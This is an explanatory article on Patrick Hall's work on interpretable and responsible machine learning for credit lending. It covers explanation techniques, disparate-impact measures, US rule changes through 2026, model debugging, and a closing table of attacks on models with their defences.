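# Patrick Hall's work on interpretable and responsible machine learning, at H2O.ai and after

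## What did Patrick Hall do at H2O.ai, and why did lenders need models explained?

Patrick Hall is a data scientist known for practical work on interpretable machine learning, the study of how to make a predictive model's behaviour understandable. Machine learning here means fitting a model to past records, such as old loans and whether borrowers repaid them, and using it to predict new cases. In the late 2010s Hall worked at H2O.ai, a Silicon Valley software company, and wrote and taught for banks, insurers and other businesses that must account for their models to regulators.

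Hall studied computational chemistry at the University of Illinois and analytics at North Carolina State University, then held research and customer-facing jobs at SAS Institute, an older maker of statistical software. By August 2017 Hall was senior director of product at H2O.ai and an adjunct professor at George Washington University, according to the speaker's biography in insideBIGDATA's *Machine Learning Interpretability with Driverless AI*. The H2O.ai job probably began some months earlier, since Hall published an essay on interpretability with the company's chief executive, SriSatish Ambati, in March 2017. Hall still held the post on 20 February 2020, when Bhutani (2020) published *Interview with Patrick Hall*. That year Hall co-founded BNH.AI, a law firm for AI risk. Conference biographies list both jobs at once, so the two overlapped. Hall left H2O.ai sometime after that February.

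The company's main commercial product in those years was Driverless AI, which builds predictive models automatically. A customer supplies a table of past cases, and the software derives new inputs from the columns, fits models and prepares one for use. This saves labour, but the customer's staff may struggle to explain the inputs and the form of the model because they chose neither. Hall was assigned to the part of the product that helped explain the models. In an undated meetup talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, he said that he was both product manager and developer for the interpretability software, and that the team read the research literature for about three months before writing any code.

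The biography on O'Reilly's *Patrick Hall* page calls the result "one of the world's first commercial applications for explainability and bias mitigation". People tend to make such claims in their own biographies, and the qualifier "one of" matters here. By March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax was promoting NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit decisions that it had constrained so that the network could produce reasons for each one. But NeuroDecision did only that job, while Hall's module served whatever models H2O.ai's customers built.

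### One refused applicant

Suppose someone applies for a credit card. The lender predicts the chance of default, meaning failure to repay, and refuses the application if the chance is too high. Lenders traditionally make this prediction with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Compared with an average applicant, a recent late payment might add 0.9 to this person's risk score, a large balance might add 0.4, and a long credit history might take off 0.3. The lender can then give the late payment as the main reason for the refusal and the balance as the second.

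A gradient boosting machine (GBM) instead adds up many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. A late payment then has no fixed weight. It may add a lot to the risk of a customer with a low credit limit and very little to that of a customer with a high one. In some narrow range, the predicted risk may even be lower for a longer delay than for a shorter one, because a few past records happened to show that pattern. Picking up combinations of inputs may let a GBM predict default better than a linear model, but it also makes the route from inputs to prediction too complex for a person to follow, which is why practitioners call such a model a black box.

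US law nonetheless requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the reasons. The lender's own validation staff and its bank examiners will want documentation of how the model works. The lender has also had to check for disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between demographic groups that arises without any intent to discriminate.

Hall mostly argued to business audiences that these obligations determine whether a better model gets used at all. In *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, a booklet for practitioners, Hall and Gill (2019) observed that more accurate predictions usually improve a lender's margins, but only if validation teams, business partners and customers accept the model. In the meetup talk, Hall blamed failed machine learning projects in large organisations on people underestimating how hard it is to put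 a complex model into service and how much it matters to be able to explain it to "their boss", colleagues and regulators. Hall added that some people in the audience's position could not use a GBM at work but still had to produce a more accurate model than last year's.

Applicants also need explanations, because it is hard to appeal a decision without knowing its basis. Hall and Gill cite Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State who in 2016 could not directly contest a proprietary model's mistaken recommendation that he stay in prison. They cite NeuroDecision as an example of the possible gains, describing it as somewhat more accurate than conventional regression while still producing the required notices. Their sources are an Equifax blog post and an earlier report that Hall co-wrote, which are better evidence that the product existed than of how much accuracy it gained.

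### How to measure disparate impact

The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the reference group's rate. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from the reference group and 180 of 400 from another group. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Twelve more approvals from the second group, or 192 of 400, would have given exactly 0.80.

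Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a rough screen for hiring practices, and lending analysts later borrowed it. Hall and Gill use the same threshold when they describe a difference in predictions beyond a reasonable limit, "often 20%".

The ratio is a crude screen. A second lender that approves 90% of the reference group and 75% of the other group has the same gap of fifteen percentage points, but it passes because its ratio is 0.83. Yet it refuses the other group two and a half times as often as the reference group (25% against 10%), while the lender that failed refuses that group only about 1.4 times as often. US rules also limit what a lender may ask about an applicant's race, sex and similar characteristics, so outside mortgages the analyst often has to estimate who belongs to which group. A low ratio never settled a legal case by itself, because a lender could defend a practice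 that had a legitimate business justification.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

Hall and Gill name about ten laws and regulations that push companies towards interpretable models. The most relevant to the refused applicant are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing model risks. The booklet warned that such rules "change over time or with political winds", and they have since changed.

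Lenders must still give applicants reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and its page *12 CFR Part 1002* lists adverse action notices among the subjects the regulation covers. The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B dealt with other subjects. A further rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders report on small-business loans, but this reporting is separate from what they must tell applicants.

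Lenders have lost the regulator's advice on how the duty to give applicants reasons applies to complex models. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that on 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions "based on complex algorithms", and Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms for notices. Under the first circular, creditors still had to give notice when they used artificial intelligence or machine learning, as the law firm Krieg DeVault explained in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. Withdrawing a circular does not change the statute, so a lender with a GBM still owes the applicant reasons but has less official help in deciding how specific they must be.

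FCRA, which requires lenders to notify people they refuse because of a credit report, is in a similar position. The Bureau withdrew several of its interpretations of the act on the same day, including those on background screening and disclosing consumers' files, but only Congress can amend the act.

On 17 April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies set no enforceable standards and promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI but covers a GBM used for credit scoring. It also treats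 complexity as a source of risk, mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model is sound, and expects banks to validate models bought from vendors even when the vendor keeps the code secret. Anyone selling a product like Driverless AI to a large bank would still have to answer much the same questions, though under less regulatory pressure.

The law on disparate impact has changed the most. Since 1977, Regulation B had contained an "effects test", under which a creditor could break the law without meaning to. In the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April, the Bureau removed the test and declared that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. It also reports that the Bureau expected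 the rule to lower compliance costs, though it had no data to quantify the reduction, and to leave some consumers with weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

The dispute is over how to read ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB points out that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The older reading was based on legislative history, chiefly a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a creditor's actions as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never ruled on which reading of ECOA is correct.

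The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the new rule in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule is in force while the case proceeds. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the briefing schedule runs to 12 January 2027, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the conservative majority there may well side with the Bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them.

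Other federal agencies have moved the same way. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). A lender would still be unwise to stop calculating the ratio. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, which matters for mortgages. New Jersey also has its own disparate-impact rule, although the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike it down, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). Hall and Gill also had a reason that doesn't depend on any statute. A company can lose customers when the news reports that its model discriminates, even if nobody can sue the company under ECOA.

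### The credit card data

Real lending data is confidential, so Hall's public examples mostly use a file of Taiwanese credit card customers from 2005, distributed by the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It covers 30,000 customers, one per row, and has 23 inputs, including the credit limit, six months of bills and payments, and the customer's age, sex, education and marital status. The target, or outcome to predict, is whether the customer defaulted on the next month's payment. About 22% did, so a model that always predicted "no default" would be right 78% of the time but would not identify any of the customers who defaulted.

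The input to remember is PAY_0, the customer's most recent repayment status. A value of −1 means that the customer paid on time, 1 means a month late, 2 two months late, and so on. (The file also contains 0 and −2, which the original description leaves undefined, and the column for the month before has the name PAY_2.)

The data fits Hall's purpose imperfectly because it covers people who already had cards and includes no applications or refusals. To calculate an adverse impact ratio, an analyst must first pick a cut-off for the predicted risk and pretend that the lender acted on it. The examples can show how a method works on realistic inputs, but not that a US regulator would accept the result.

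### Writing and talks, and who paid

Hall's main public work on the subject from these years runs as follows:

- March 2017: an essay for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, with Wen Phan and Ambati, surveying ways to interpret models.
- August 2017: a presentation on Driverless AI with Andy Steinbach, who led the chipmaker NVIDIA's AI work in financial services.
- April 2018: the first edition of the booklet with Gill, and a New York meetup talk on the "good, bad, and ugly" of the field.
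- Summer 2018: a talk and proceedings paper for the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large US statistics conference.
- September 2018: a half-day tutorial in New York, in which Hall, Wadhwa and Chan (2018), in *Practical techniques for interpreting machine learning models*, worked through the credit card data in the programming language Python.
- March 2019: an article on the security of models, and a San Francisco version of the tutorial, Hall (2019), *Practical techniques for interpretable machine learning*.
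- June 2019: a paper proposing guidelines for the responsible use of explanations.
- August 2019: the booklet's second edition. Posts on debugging models had followed by February 2020.

H2O.ai employed Hall throughout and had a product to sell. The second edition of the booklet opens with an advertisement for Driverless AI with a 21-day free trial. Its copyright page contains a notice of "a collaboration between O'Reilly and H2O" that refers to O'Reilly's statement of editorial independence but gives no sums. H2O.ai also sponsored the meetup and hosted the tutorial's exercises on its own servers.

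That is relevant to the booklet's more optimistic claims, such as Hall and Gill's promise that "you can now have your accuracy and interpretability cake" and eat it. A vendor of explainable models would like customers to believe this. But Hall's examples ran on open-source packages, and anyone could download the code and check them without buying anything. Hall also gave the San Francisco class a reading list of critics, headed by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's paper "Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions", which attacks much of what the tutorial taught.

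## How did Hall say a model should be explained, and how did the advice change?

Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), in *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, drew up a scheme for sorting models and the techniques for explaining them, and Hall and Gill kept it in both editions of their booklet. It grades models by the shape of the relationship between each input and the prediction:

- Linear and monotonic (high interpretability): each input moves the prediction at a fixed rate and in one direction only, as in a lender's traditional model.
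- Nonlinear and monotonic (medium): a longer payment delay never lowers the predicted risk, but the second month may add more than the first.
- Nonlinear and nonmonotonic (low): a longer delay may raise the risk at one point and lower it at another, as can happen in an ordinary GBM.

The grades depend on the shape of the function a model learns, not on the model's size, so a GBM with a hundred deep trees can earn the middle grade if its prediction only rises or only falls as each input increases.

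The rest of the scheme classifies explanation techniques. A global technique describes a model's behaviour across all customers, and a local one explains the prediction for one customer or a small group. A model-agnostic technique needs only a model's inputs and predictions, so it works on almost any model. A model-specific technique uses the internals of one type of model, such as decision trees, which often makes it more accurate. Hall and Gill also asked whether a technique helps people understand how a model reaches its predictions or gives them grounds to trust the model.

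### Partial dependence and ICE curves

Suppose a lender wants to know how a GBM treats PAY_0, the latest repayment status. The analyst sets PAY_0 to −1 for every customer in the file, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same with PAY_0 at 0, 1, 2 and so on. Plotted against PAY_0, the averages form a partial dependence curve:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ g(v, customer i's other inputs)

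Here g is the model, v is the value given to PAY_0, and the sum runs over all N customers. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is calculated the same way, but for a single customer, without averaging.

Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, drew partial dependence and ICE curves for a GBM trained on the Taiwanese credit card data. The average predicted risk was low for customers up to one month late, jumped at two months and then levelled off. The customers with the lowest and highest predicted risks did not show the same jump. When ICE curves depart from the average like this, there is often an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

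A partial dependence curve can mislead because it shows an average. If a longer delay raised the risk by 0.1 for half the customers and lowered it by 0.1 for the rest, the curve would be flat. The method can also create unrealistic customers, such as someone two months late on bills of zero. Hall and Gill therefore added accumulated local effect plots in the second edition. These plots measure how the prediction changes over short ranges of an input, using only customers whose real values fall in each range.

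### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that imitates the GBM. The analyst trains it on the original inputs, using the GBM's predictions as the target instead of the real defaults. Inputs that appear high up or often in the tree are probably important to the GBM. Inputs that appear on the same branch may interact.

On the card data, Hall's three-level tree had an average R² of 0.86 against the GBM's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The tree predicted the lowest risk for customers who were not behind on their latest bill and whose second most recent payment was at least NT$4,747.50. It predicted the highest risk for customers who were at least two months late, had also been late on an earlier bill, and had a fourth most recent bill below NT$17,399.50. A bank's validation staff could use the tree to find patterns they would probably question, such as a smaller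 bill going with a higher risk.

But an R² of 0.86 measures only how closely the tree matches the GBM, and the tree still misses part of the variation in the GBM's predictions. Hall and Gill acknowledged from the first edition that there are "few, possibly no, theoretical guarantees" that a surrogate represents the original model.

### LIME

Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) apply the surrogate idea to one case. The software generates cases resembling the applicant, runs the GBM on each, gives more weight to those nearest the applicant, and fits a linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model h that minimises

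L(g, h, π) + Ω(h)

where L measures the mismatch between h and the original model g, π supplies the weights for closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. The penalty usually sets the weakest coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Multiplying each remaining coefficient by the applicant's value for that input gives the input's contribution, counted from the linear model's intercept.

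Hall tested LIME on simulated data in which four inputs determined the outcome and eight were noise, so the right answer was known. He also switched about 15% of the outcomes at random. He then used LIME to explain a low, a middling and a high prediction from a GBM. The linear models that LIME fitted had R² values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. For the middling case, the GBM predicted 0.30 and the linear model predicted 0.47. For the high prediction, LIME ranked one of the noise inputs as the largest contributor.

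A lender that sent out such an explanation would be giving a false reason. Hall advised checking the fit and the intercept every time, and treating a poor fit as a sign that the model is too irregular in that region for a linear explanation.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

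To illustrate the calculation, suppose the predicted default risk is 0.20 with neither a late payment nor a low payment, 0.50 with only a late payment, 0.25 with only a low payment, and 0.65 with both. For simplicity, the starting point is 0.20, so an applicant with both factors is 0.45 above it.

The late payment adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.40 if it enters second (from 0.25 to 0.65), so its share is the mean, 0.35. The low payment adds 0.05 if it enters first and 0.15 if it enters second, so its share is 0.10. The shares add up to 0.45, the rise to be explained.

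A cruder method in the booklet, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), removes one input at a time from the full case. It would attribute 0.40 to the late payment and 0.15 to the low payment. These add up to 0.55 because LOCO counts the extra risk from having both factors once for each factor.

With P inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ s! (P − s − 1)! / P! ] × [ g(S with j) − g(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here s is the number of inputs in S, and g(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. In the example, P is 2, so both fractions are 1/2.

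The 23 inputs of the card data have more than eight million possible subsets. Tree SHAP, a version for tree-based models, uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating every subset, and it needs no surrogate. On Hall's simulated data, Tree SHAP gave the noise input only a small contribution to the high prediction, whereas LIME had ranked it first. For the middling prediction, both methods gave that input a sizeable contribution, and Hall concluded that the GBM itself was probably overemphasising it.

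Hall then used Tree SHAP to write reasons for refusing further credit to a card customer at the 90th percentile of predicted risk. The reasons were that the latest and fourth most recent payments were each two months late, and that the third most recent payment amount was zero. These resemble the reasons in an adverse action notice, but Hall and Gill pointed out in the second edition that a lender must still match such reasons to legally accepted ones.

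Tree SHAP measures how much each input moves a prediction away from the average prediction, but an applicant is refused for falling on the wrong side of a cut-off, which may be far from that average. The input that contributes most to the difference from the average may therefore not be the one that would have changed the decision.

### From a trade-off to no trade-off

In April 2018, Hall and Gill called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability "a fundamental trade-off". They proposed accepting a rough explanation of an accurate model, arguing that it could be at least as valuable as an exact explanation of a linear model that fits the data badly.

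In the second edition, sixteen months later, they wrote that the trade-off "has been broken" and may never have existed, citing Cynthia Rudin's paper in a footnote. In 2018 they had recommended starting with an interpretable model if interpretability was paramount, and offered explanation techniques for projects where accuracy came first. In 2019 they recommended more interpretable models for any use that was high-stakes or affected people. Shapley values, which they had described in 2018 as a "promising newer technique" among several, were now their first choice, and they advised readers to "Use Shapley if you can".

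Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) ran the best test of the new claim in Hall's own work, in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*. They trained an ordinary GBM and a monotonic one, whose training rules out any split that would move the prediction in the wrong direction. They also trained an ordinary neural network and an "explainable" one, built from small networks whose behaviour an analyst can plot. They used a simulated dataset and US mortgage records for 2018, where the task was to predict which loans carried unusually high interest rates. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

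| Model | AUC, simulated data | AUC, mortgage data |
|---|---|---|
| GBM | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Monotonic GBM | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Neural network | 0.850 | 0.871 |
| Explainable neural network | 0.851 | 0.868 |

The constraints worsened the GBM's fit slightly and the neural network's hardly at all. Gill and colleagues found that, averaged over eight measures of fit, the monotonic GBM did about 2% worse than the ordinary one on the simulated data and about 3.5% worse on the mortgage data.

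Accuracy on the mortgage data fell from 79.5% to 76.5% with the constraints, but the drop deserves little weight. The published rates imply that only about one loan in ten was high-priced, so a model that never predicted a high price would have been right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the four models.

These results suggest only that certain constraints did little harm to performance on two datasets. They don't show that the trade-off never existed, because the comparison includes neither a linear model nor a single small tree, the models that a person can most easily read. In Hall's credit card examples, a simple decision tree reached an AUC of 0.74 and a monotonic GBM reached 0.781. The figures come from separate exercises and allow only a rough comparison, but the gap is larger than any loss from constraints in the table.

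Much therefore depends on whether a monotonic GBM counts as interpretable. Descriptions of these models became more cautious even as the headline claim became bolder. Hall and colleagues called them "highly interpretable" in the 2017 essay. They were "interpretable" in the first edition's taxonomy and "fairly interpretable" in the second's. The claim that the trade-off "has been broken" is much easier to defend if a model only has to be fairly interpretable.

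### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Late payments and low payments tend to go together. One GBM might rely mainly on repayment status and another on payment amounts, and both might predict default equally well. The lender would then give the same refused applicant different main reasons depending on which model it kept. The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem "the multiplicity of good models" in 2001.

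Hall and Gill described a surface whose height is the model's error for each choice of weights. For a linear model, the surface is a bowl with one lowest point, so retraining on slightly different data gives nearly the same weights and the same reasons for its predictions. For a complex model, the surface has many valleys of similar depth, and training may end in any of them.

In 2018 Hall and his colleagues advised using several explanation techniques and checking whether their results agree. This helps catch a faulty technique, but the results can agree for one model even when an equally good model would lead to different explanations. In the second edition they conceded that there is "no remedy" for this problem and recommended constrained models, which should change less when retrained. They also suggested that Shapley values often account for variations among similar models. This is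 doubtful, because Shapley values are calculated by leaving inputs out of one trained model, not by training others.

They also saw an advantage in having many models that predict equally well, because a lender can search them for one with less disparate impact or clearer explanations.

### The four guidelines and the critics

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, reduced the revised advice to four rules:

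1. Use explanations to understand a model. They are not enough to establish trust, since a model can be easy to explain and still rely far too heavily on one input.
2. Learn how people abuse explanations, for instance to make a biased model look fair.
3. Support surrogate models with techniques that work directly on the original model.
4. Use highly interpretable models for decisions that are life-altering or critical to an organisation's mission.

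Their example for the third rule shows that a surrogate may add little. They fitted a LIME-style linear model to a decision tree's predictions for all card customers at least two months late on payments, so it described a segment rather than a single customer. They judged the R² of 0.73 fairly good and the intercept of 0.77 logical, and recommended reading the result alongside Shapley values.

But the intercept accounts for nearly all of the predicted risk. Each late-payment coefficient changes it by less than one percentage point, and a bill of NT$100,000 adds about a third of a point. A reader learns little from the linear model except that customers this late are very risky. The predicted risk also rises slightly with the size of the latest payment, which would be a strange reason to refuse someone credit.

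Rudin argued that any explanation simpler than the black-box model it describes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it. Rudin also held that a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box when the data has meaningful columns, as credit histories do, so there is little excuse for using a black box in a high-stakes decision.

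The first argument applies only partly to Shapley values, because they add up exactly to the model's prediction. They still leave out some information. In the invented example, the late payment's Shapley value is 0.35, but the applicant's risk would fall by 0.40 without the late payment.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a dishonest modeller can exploit LIME and some versions of SHAP. These methods query a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. Slack's team built models that detected the artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them, while discriminating against real people. The explanations then attributed the models' decisions to harmless inputs. Tree SHAP should be harder to fool this way when it works from the trees themselves, but a regulator who sees only the lender's explanations cannot easily tell what produced them. Hall and colleagues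 cited the result and described LIME as vulnerable to manipulation.

Hall and colleagues replied to the critics that interpretable models and explanations can be used together. A lender can train a single decision tree, which staff can read from top to bottom, and add Shapley values to show how much each input contributed to an applicant's score. They thereby concede Rudin's main point about high-stakes decisions, and their argument is persuasive for a single tree, with one complication. In their example, the Shapley values gave weight to inputs that were not on the applicant's path through the tree. They thought this would help keep notices consistent across similar models, but an applicant might reasonably object to a reason based on an input the tree never used in their case.

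The reply is weaker for the monotonic GBM, which they also count as highly interpretable. Hall's version for the card data used 100 rounds of training and allowed trees up to 15 levels deep. That is too much for a person to read, so the applicant's reasons still have to come from a post-hoc explanation. The constraints guarantee that a longer delay never lowers the predicted risk, if the analyst chose the right directions. Hall took the directions from the sign of each input's correlation with default in the same data, which may be why a smaller bill counted against a customer.

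## How did Hall propose to find faults and attacks that explanations miss?

Shapley values and monotonic constraints help a lender give reasons for a refusal, but neither shows whether the prediction behind it was right. Hall and colleagues illustrated this in their 2019 guidelines paper with an unconstrained GBM trained on the Taiwanese card data. Shapley values showed that the model relied heavily on PAY_0, the latest repayment status. Residuals, the differences between predictions and outcomes, showed that this reliance often led the GBM to miss defaults among customers who were at most a month late and to predict default for customers further behind who then paid. They concluded that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

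They called finding and fixing such faults model debugging. Constraints alone did not fix this one. In *Residual analysis for model debugging*, a notebook of worked code, Hall (2019) trained a monotonic GBM on the same data and tested it on 9,054 customers kept out of training. He treated any predicted risk above 0.25 as a prediction of default.

| PAY_0 | Customers who defaulted | Defaulters the model caught | Payers it wrongly flagged |
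|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (on time) | 16.8% | 26.7% | 8.7% |
| 0 (undefined) | 12.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 (a month late) | 32.5% | 93.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 (two months late) | 70.9% | 100% | 100% |

Once a customer was two months late, nothing else in the file could change the decision. Hall called this over-emphasis of PAY_0 and warned that the errors could get worse in a recession, when more people with good records might suddenly default.

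The warning is sensible, but the evidence doesn't fully support the diagnosis. Large residuals come from confident predictions that turn out wrong, so any model that makes good use of a strong input will produce this pattern. About 71% of the customers who were two months late defaulted, so predicting default for all of them is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes those who paid. The fault may lie in the data, which has no information on income or employment. Hall also allowed for this and suggested collecting more inputs.

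### Four ways to look for faults

Hall and Burt (2019) described four methods in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, an article published that December. Andrew Burt is the lawyer with whom Hall started a law firm the following year. The two argued that the usual measures of fit reveal little about discrimination, security, privacy or how a model will decay as the world changes.

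**Sensitivity analysis** examines what a model predicts for invented or altered customers. On the card data, this kind of search found strikingly high predicted risks for customers whose last two payments were both low. In a companion notebook, Hall (2019) used Shapley values, partial dependence and ICE curves to decide where to search. A cruder version feeds the model large amounts of random data, which can expose software and arithmetic bugs. Hall and Burt recommended it to anyone who didn't know where to begin.

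The weakness is that an invented customer has no real outcome, so an analyst can see that a prediction is extreme but has to judge whether it is wrong. For example, a high predicted risk may be correct for someone who has paid almost nothing. The search also covers only the combinations that someone chose or a random number generator produced.

**Residual analysis** needs predictions and known outcomes. Hall's notebook used the log loss, which for a predicted default risk p is

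−ln(p) if the customer defaulted, and −ln(1 − p) if the customer paid

The average loss over the test customers was 0.43. The worst case was a man with a credit limit of NT$500,000 who had just paid NT$81,690. The model estimated his risk of default at 0.8%, but he defaulted, giving a loss of 4.83. Hall then calculated Shapley values for the error instead of the prediction. The main contributions to the error came from the large payment (0.61) and the high credit limit (0.40), both signs of a good customer.

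Hall and Burt acknowledged that residuals are hard to use in live monitoring because the true outcome is known only later. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so its residuals cover only the applicants it accepted.

Hall also trained small decision trees to predict the residuals, one for customers who paid and another for those who defaulted. Both had an R² of about 0.89, which Hall took as a sign of strong patterns that the GBM had missed. That inference is mistaken because, among customers who paid, the residual is −ln(1 − p), which depends only on the GBM's prediction, p. The tree for these customers is therefore a surrogate for the GBM, and it would fit about as well even if the GBM had nothing left to learn.

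**Benchmark models** are simpler models that the lender already trusts. The analyst scores the same customers with the benchmark and the model being tested, then studies where the two disagree. Hall's linear benchmark had a worse average log loss than the GBM (0.461 against 0.426), but it was right about 502 customers whom the GBM got wrong. Of these, 492 paid even though the GBM had predicted default.

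Part of this difference comes from the cut-offs, which were 0.25 for the GBM and 0.30 for the linear model. At least half of the 502 had a GBM score below 0.30, so using the same cut-off for both models would have removed much of the disagreement. A benchmark is still easy to run and, unlike residuals, can be used when the lender makes a decision. But it cannot catch an error that both models make, and when they disagree, the lender doesn't yet know which one is right.

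**Security audits** add known attacks on machine learning to the hacking exercises a company already runs on its own systems. They can show whether an outsider could alter a model's decisions or extract personal data from it. They test only for attacks somebody has already described.

### What to do about a fault

Hall and Burt listed seven remedies. Four are fairly general: collect more representative data, prefer interpretable models, monitor the model after release, and screen live inputs for anomalies. The fifth is for discrimination, where they suggested hiring more varied teams, reweighting the training data, choosing the model's settings and cut-off with fairness in mind, or changing predictions afterwards. The last two, model editing and model assertions, act directly on a known fault.

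Model editing means changing the model by hand. It works best on models such as the GA2M, also known as an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate functions of one or two inputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

An analyst can plot each function in a GA2M and look for anything objectionable. If the curve for the latest bill made a smaller bill count against the customer, as in Hall's constrained GBM, the analyst could flatten that curve without changing the rest of the formula. Hall and Burt thought other models could also be edited if they produced readable code. That is optimistic for the GBM in Hall's notebook, where the same pattern could be spread over 62 deep trees. Even a GA2M would need to be tested again after an edit, because its other functions were fitted alongside the faulty one.

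A model assertion applies a business rule to a model's predictions without changing the model. One of their examples was to check a customer's age before acting on a recommendation to advertise alcohol. Another was to look for large prepayments when a model predicts that a wealthy customer is about to default.

Hall's notebook derived an assertion from one of the residual trees. It covered customers who were at least two months late on the latest payment, had also been late in two particular earlier months, and whose second most recent bill was below NT$18,776.50. Hall proposed that the lender could score these customers with another model, send them to a caseworker, blank out some of their inputs, or predict the average default rate.

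The last option would have been a bad mistake because the average default rate was about 22%, below the 25% cut-off. The lender would have approved everyone the rule covered, and these were some of the riskiest customers in the file. The problem arose because the residual tree found where the GBM predicted a high risk, not where it was usually wrong. Before using an assertion, a lender should check how often the model errs among all the customers the assertion covers, and until that is clear, a caseworker is the safer choice.

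### A test for discrimination

Hall and colleagues also tested a monotonic GBM for disparate impact, with men as the reference group. They reported an adverse impact ratio of 0.8869 for women, which passes the four-fifths rule. They then compared false omission rates:

false omission rate = missed defaults / all customers predicted to pay

The women's rate divided by the men's was 0.7866, just under 0.8. If 10% of the approved men defaulted, about 7.9% of the approved women would. The model therefore seemed to accept worse risks among men, and the paper suggested that men might be getting credit they could not repay at the expense of women who could.

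To remedy this, they proposed raising the cut-off slightly. The model refuses only customers whose predicted risk exceeds the cut-off, so it would then approve more men and more women. Defaults would normally rise too.

The value 0.7866 has little legal weight. Hall and colleagues cautioned that the four-fifths rule is meant for the adverse impact ratio, and that applying it to other measures is often irrelevant in US compliance and litigation.

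The figure of 0.8869 is ambiguous because the guidelines paper does not report the approval rates behind it. Women in this data default less often than men, so one would expect a model to approve them more often. Published error rates for the GBM in Hall's residual notebook imply that it would approve about 76% of women and 70% of men, a ratio of 1.08. But an inactive line in the same code defines "adverse impact" as how often the model predicts default, and on that definition the ratio is 0.81. If the guidelines paper used that definition too, 0.8869 would mean that the model refused women less often than men.

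Hall (2019) conceded in a notebook on disparate impact that the analysis depends heavily on the user's choice of thresholds and reference group, and that it neither finds the source of a disparity nor removes it. To look for the source, Hall and colleagues suggested averaging Shapley values within each demographic group. They also advised using constrained models, because an unconstrained model can treat two similar people differently without changing the group averages.

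### Six attacks on a model

Faults can also be deliberate. Hall's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, published by O'Reilly in March 2019, described six kinds of attack and ways to prevent or detect them.

| Attack | Attacker's aim | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alter training records so that the model favours or harms certain people | Disparate impact tests, residual analysis, checks on predictions for the company's own staff |
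| Watermark | Hide a trigger in the live scoring code that produces a chosen result | Version control, rejection of impossible inputs, anomaly detection |
| Inversion | Copy the model, or learn about its training data, from its predictions | Authentication, limits on rapid requests, practice attacks by the company |
| Membership inference | Learn whether a particular person was in the training data | As for inversion, plus privacy-preserving models and alerts for requests that closely match training records |
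| Adversarial example | Obtain a chosen prediction with an unusual combination of inputs | Benchmark models, sensitivity analysis, anomaly detection |
| Impersonation | Pass as the kind of customer who gets a good result | Authentication, screening for near-duplicate requests |

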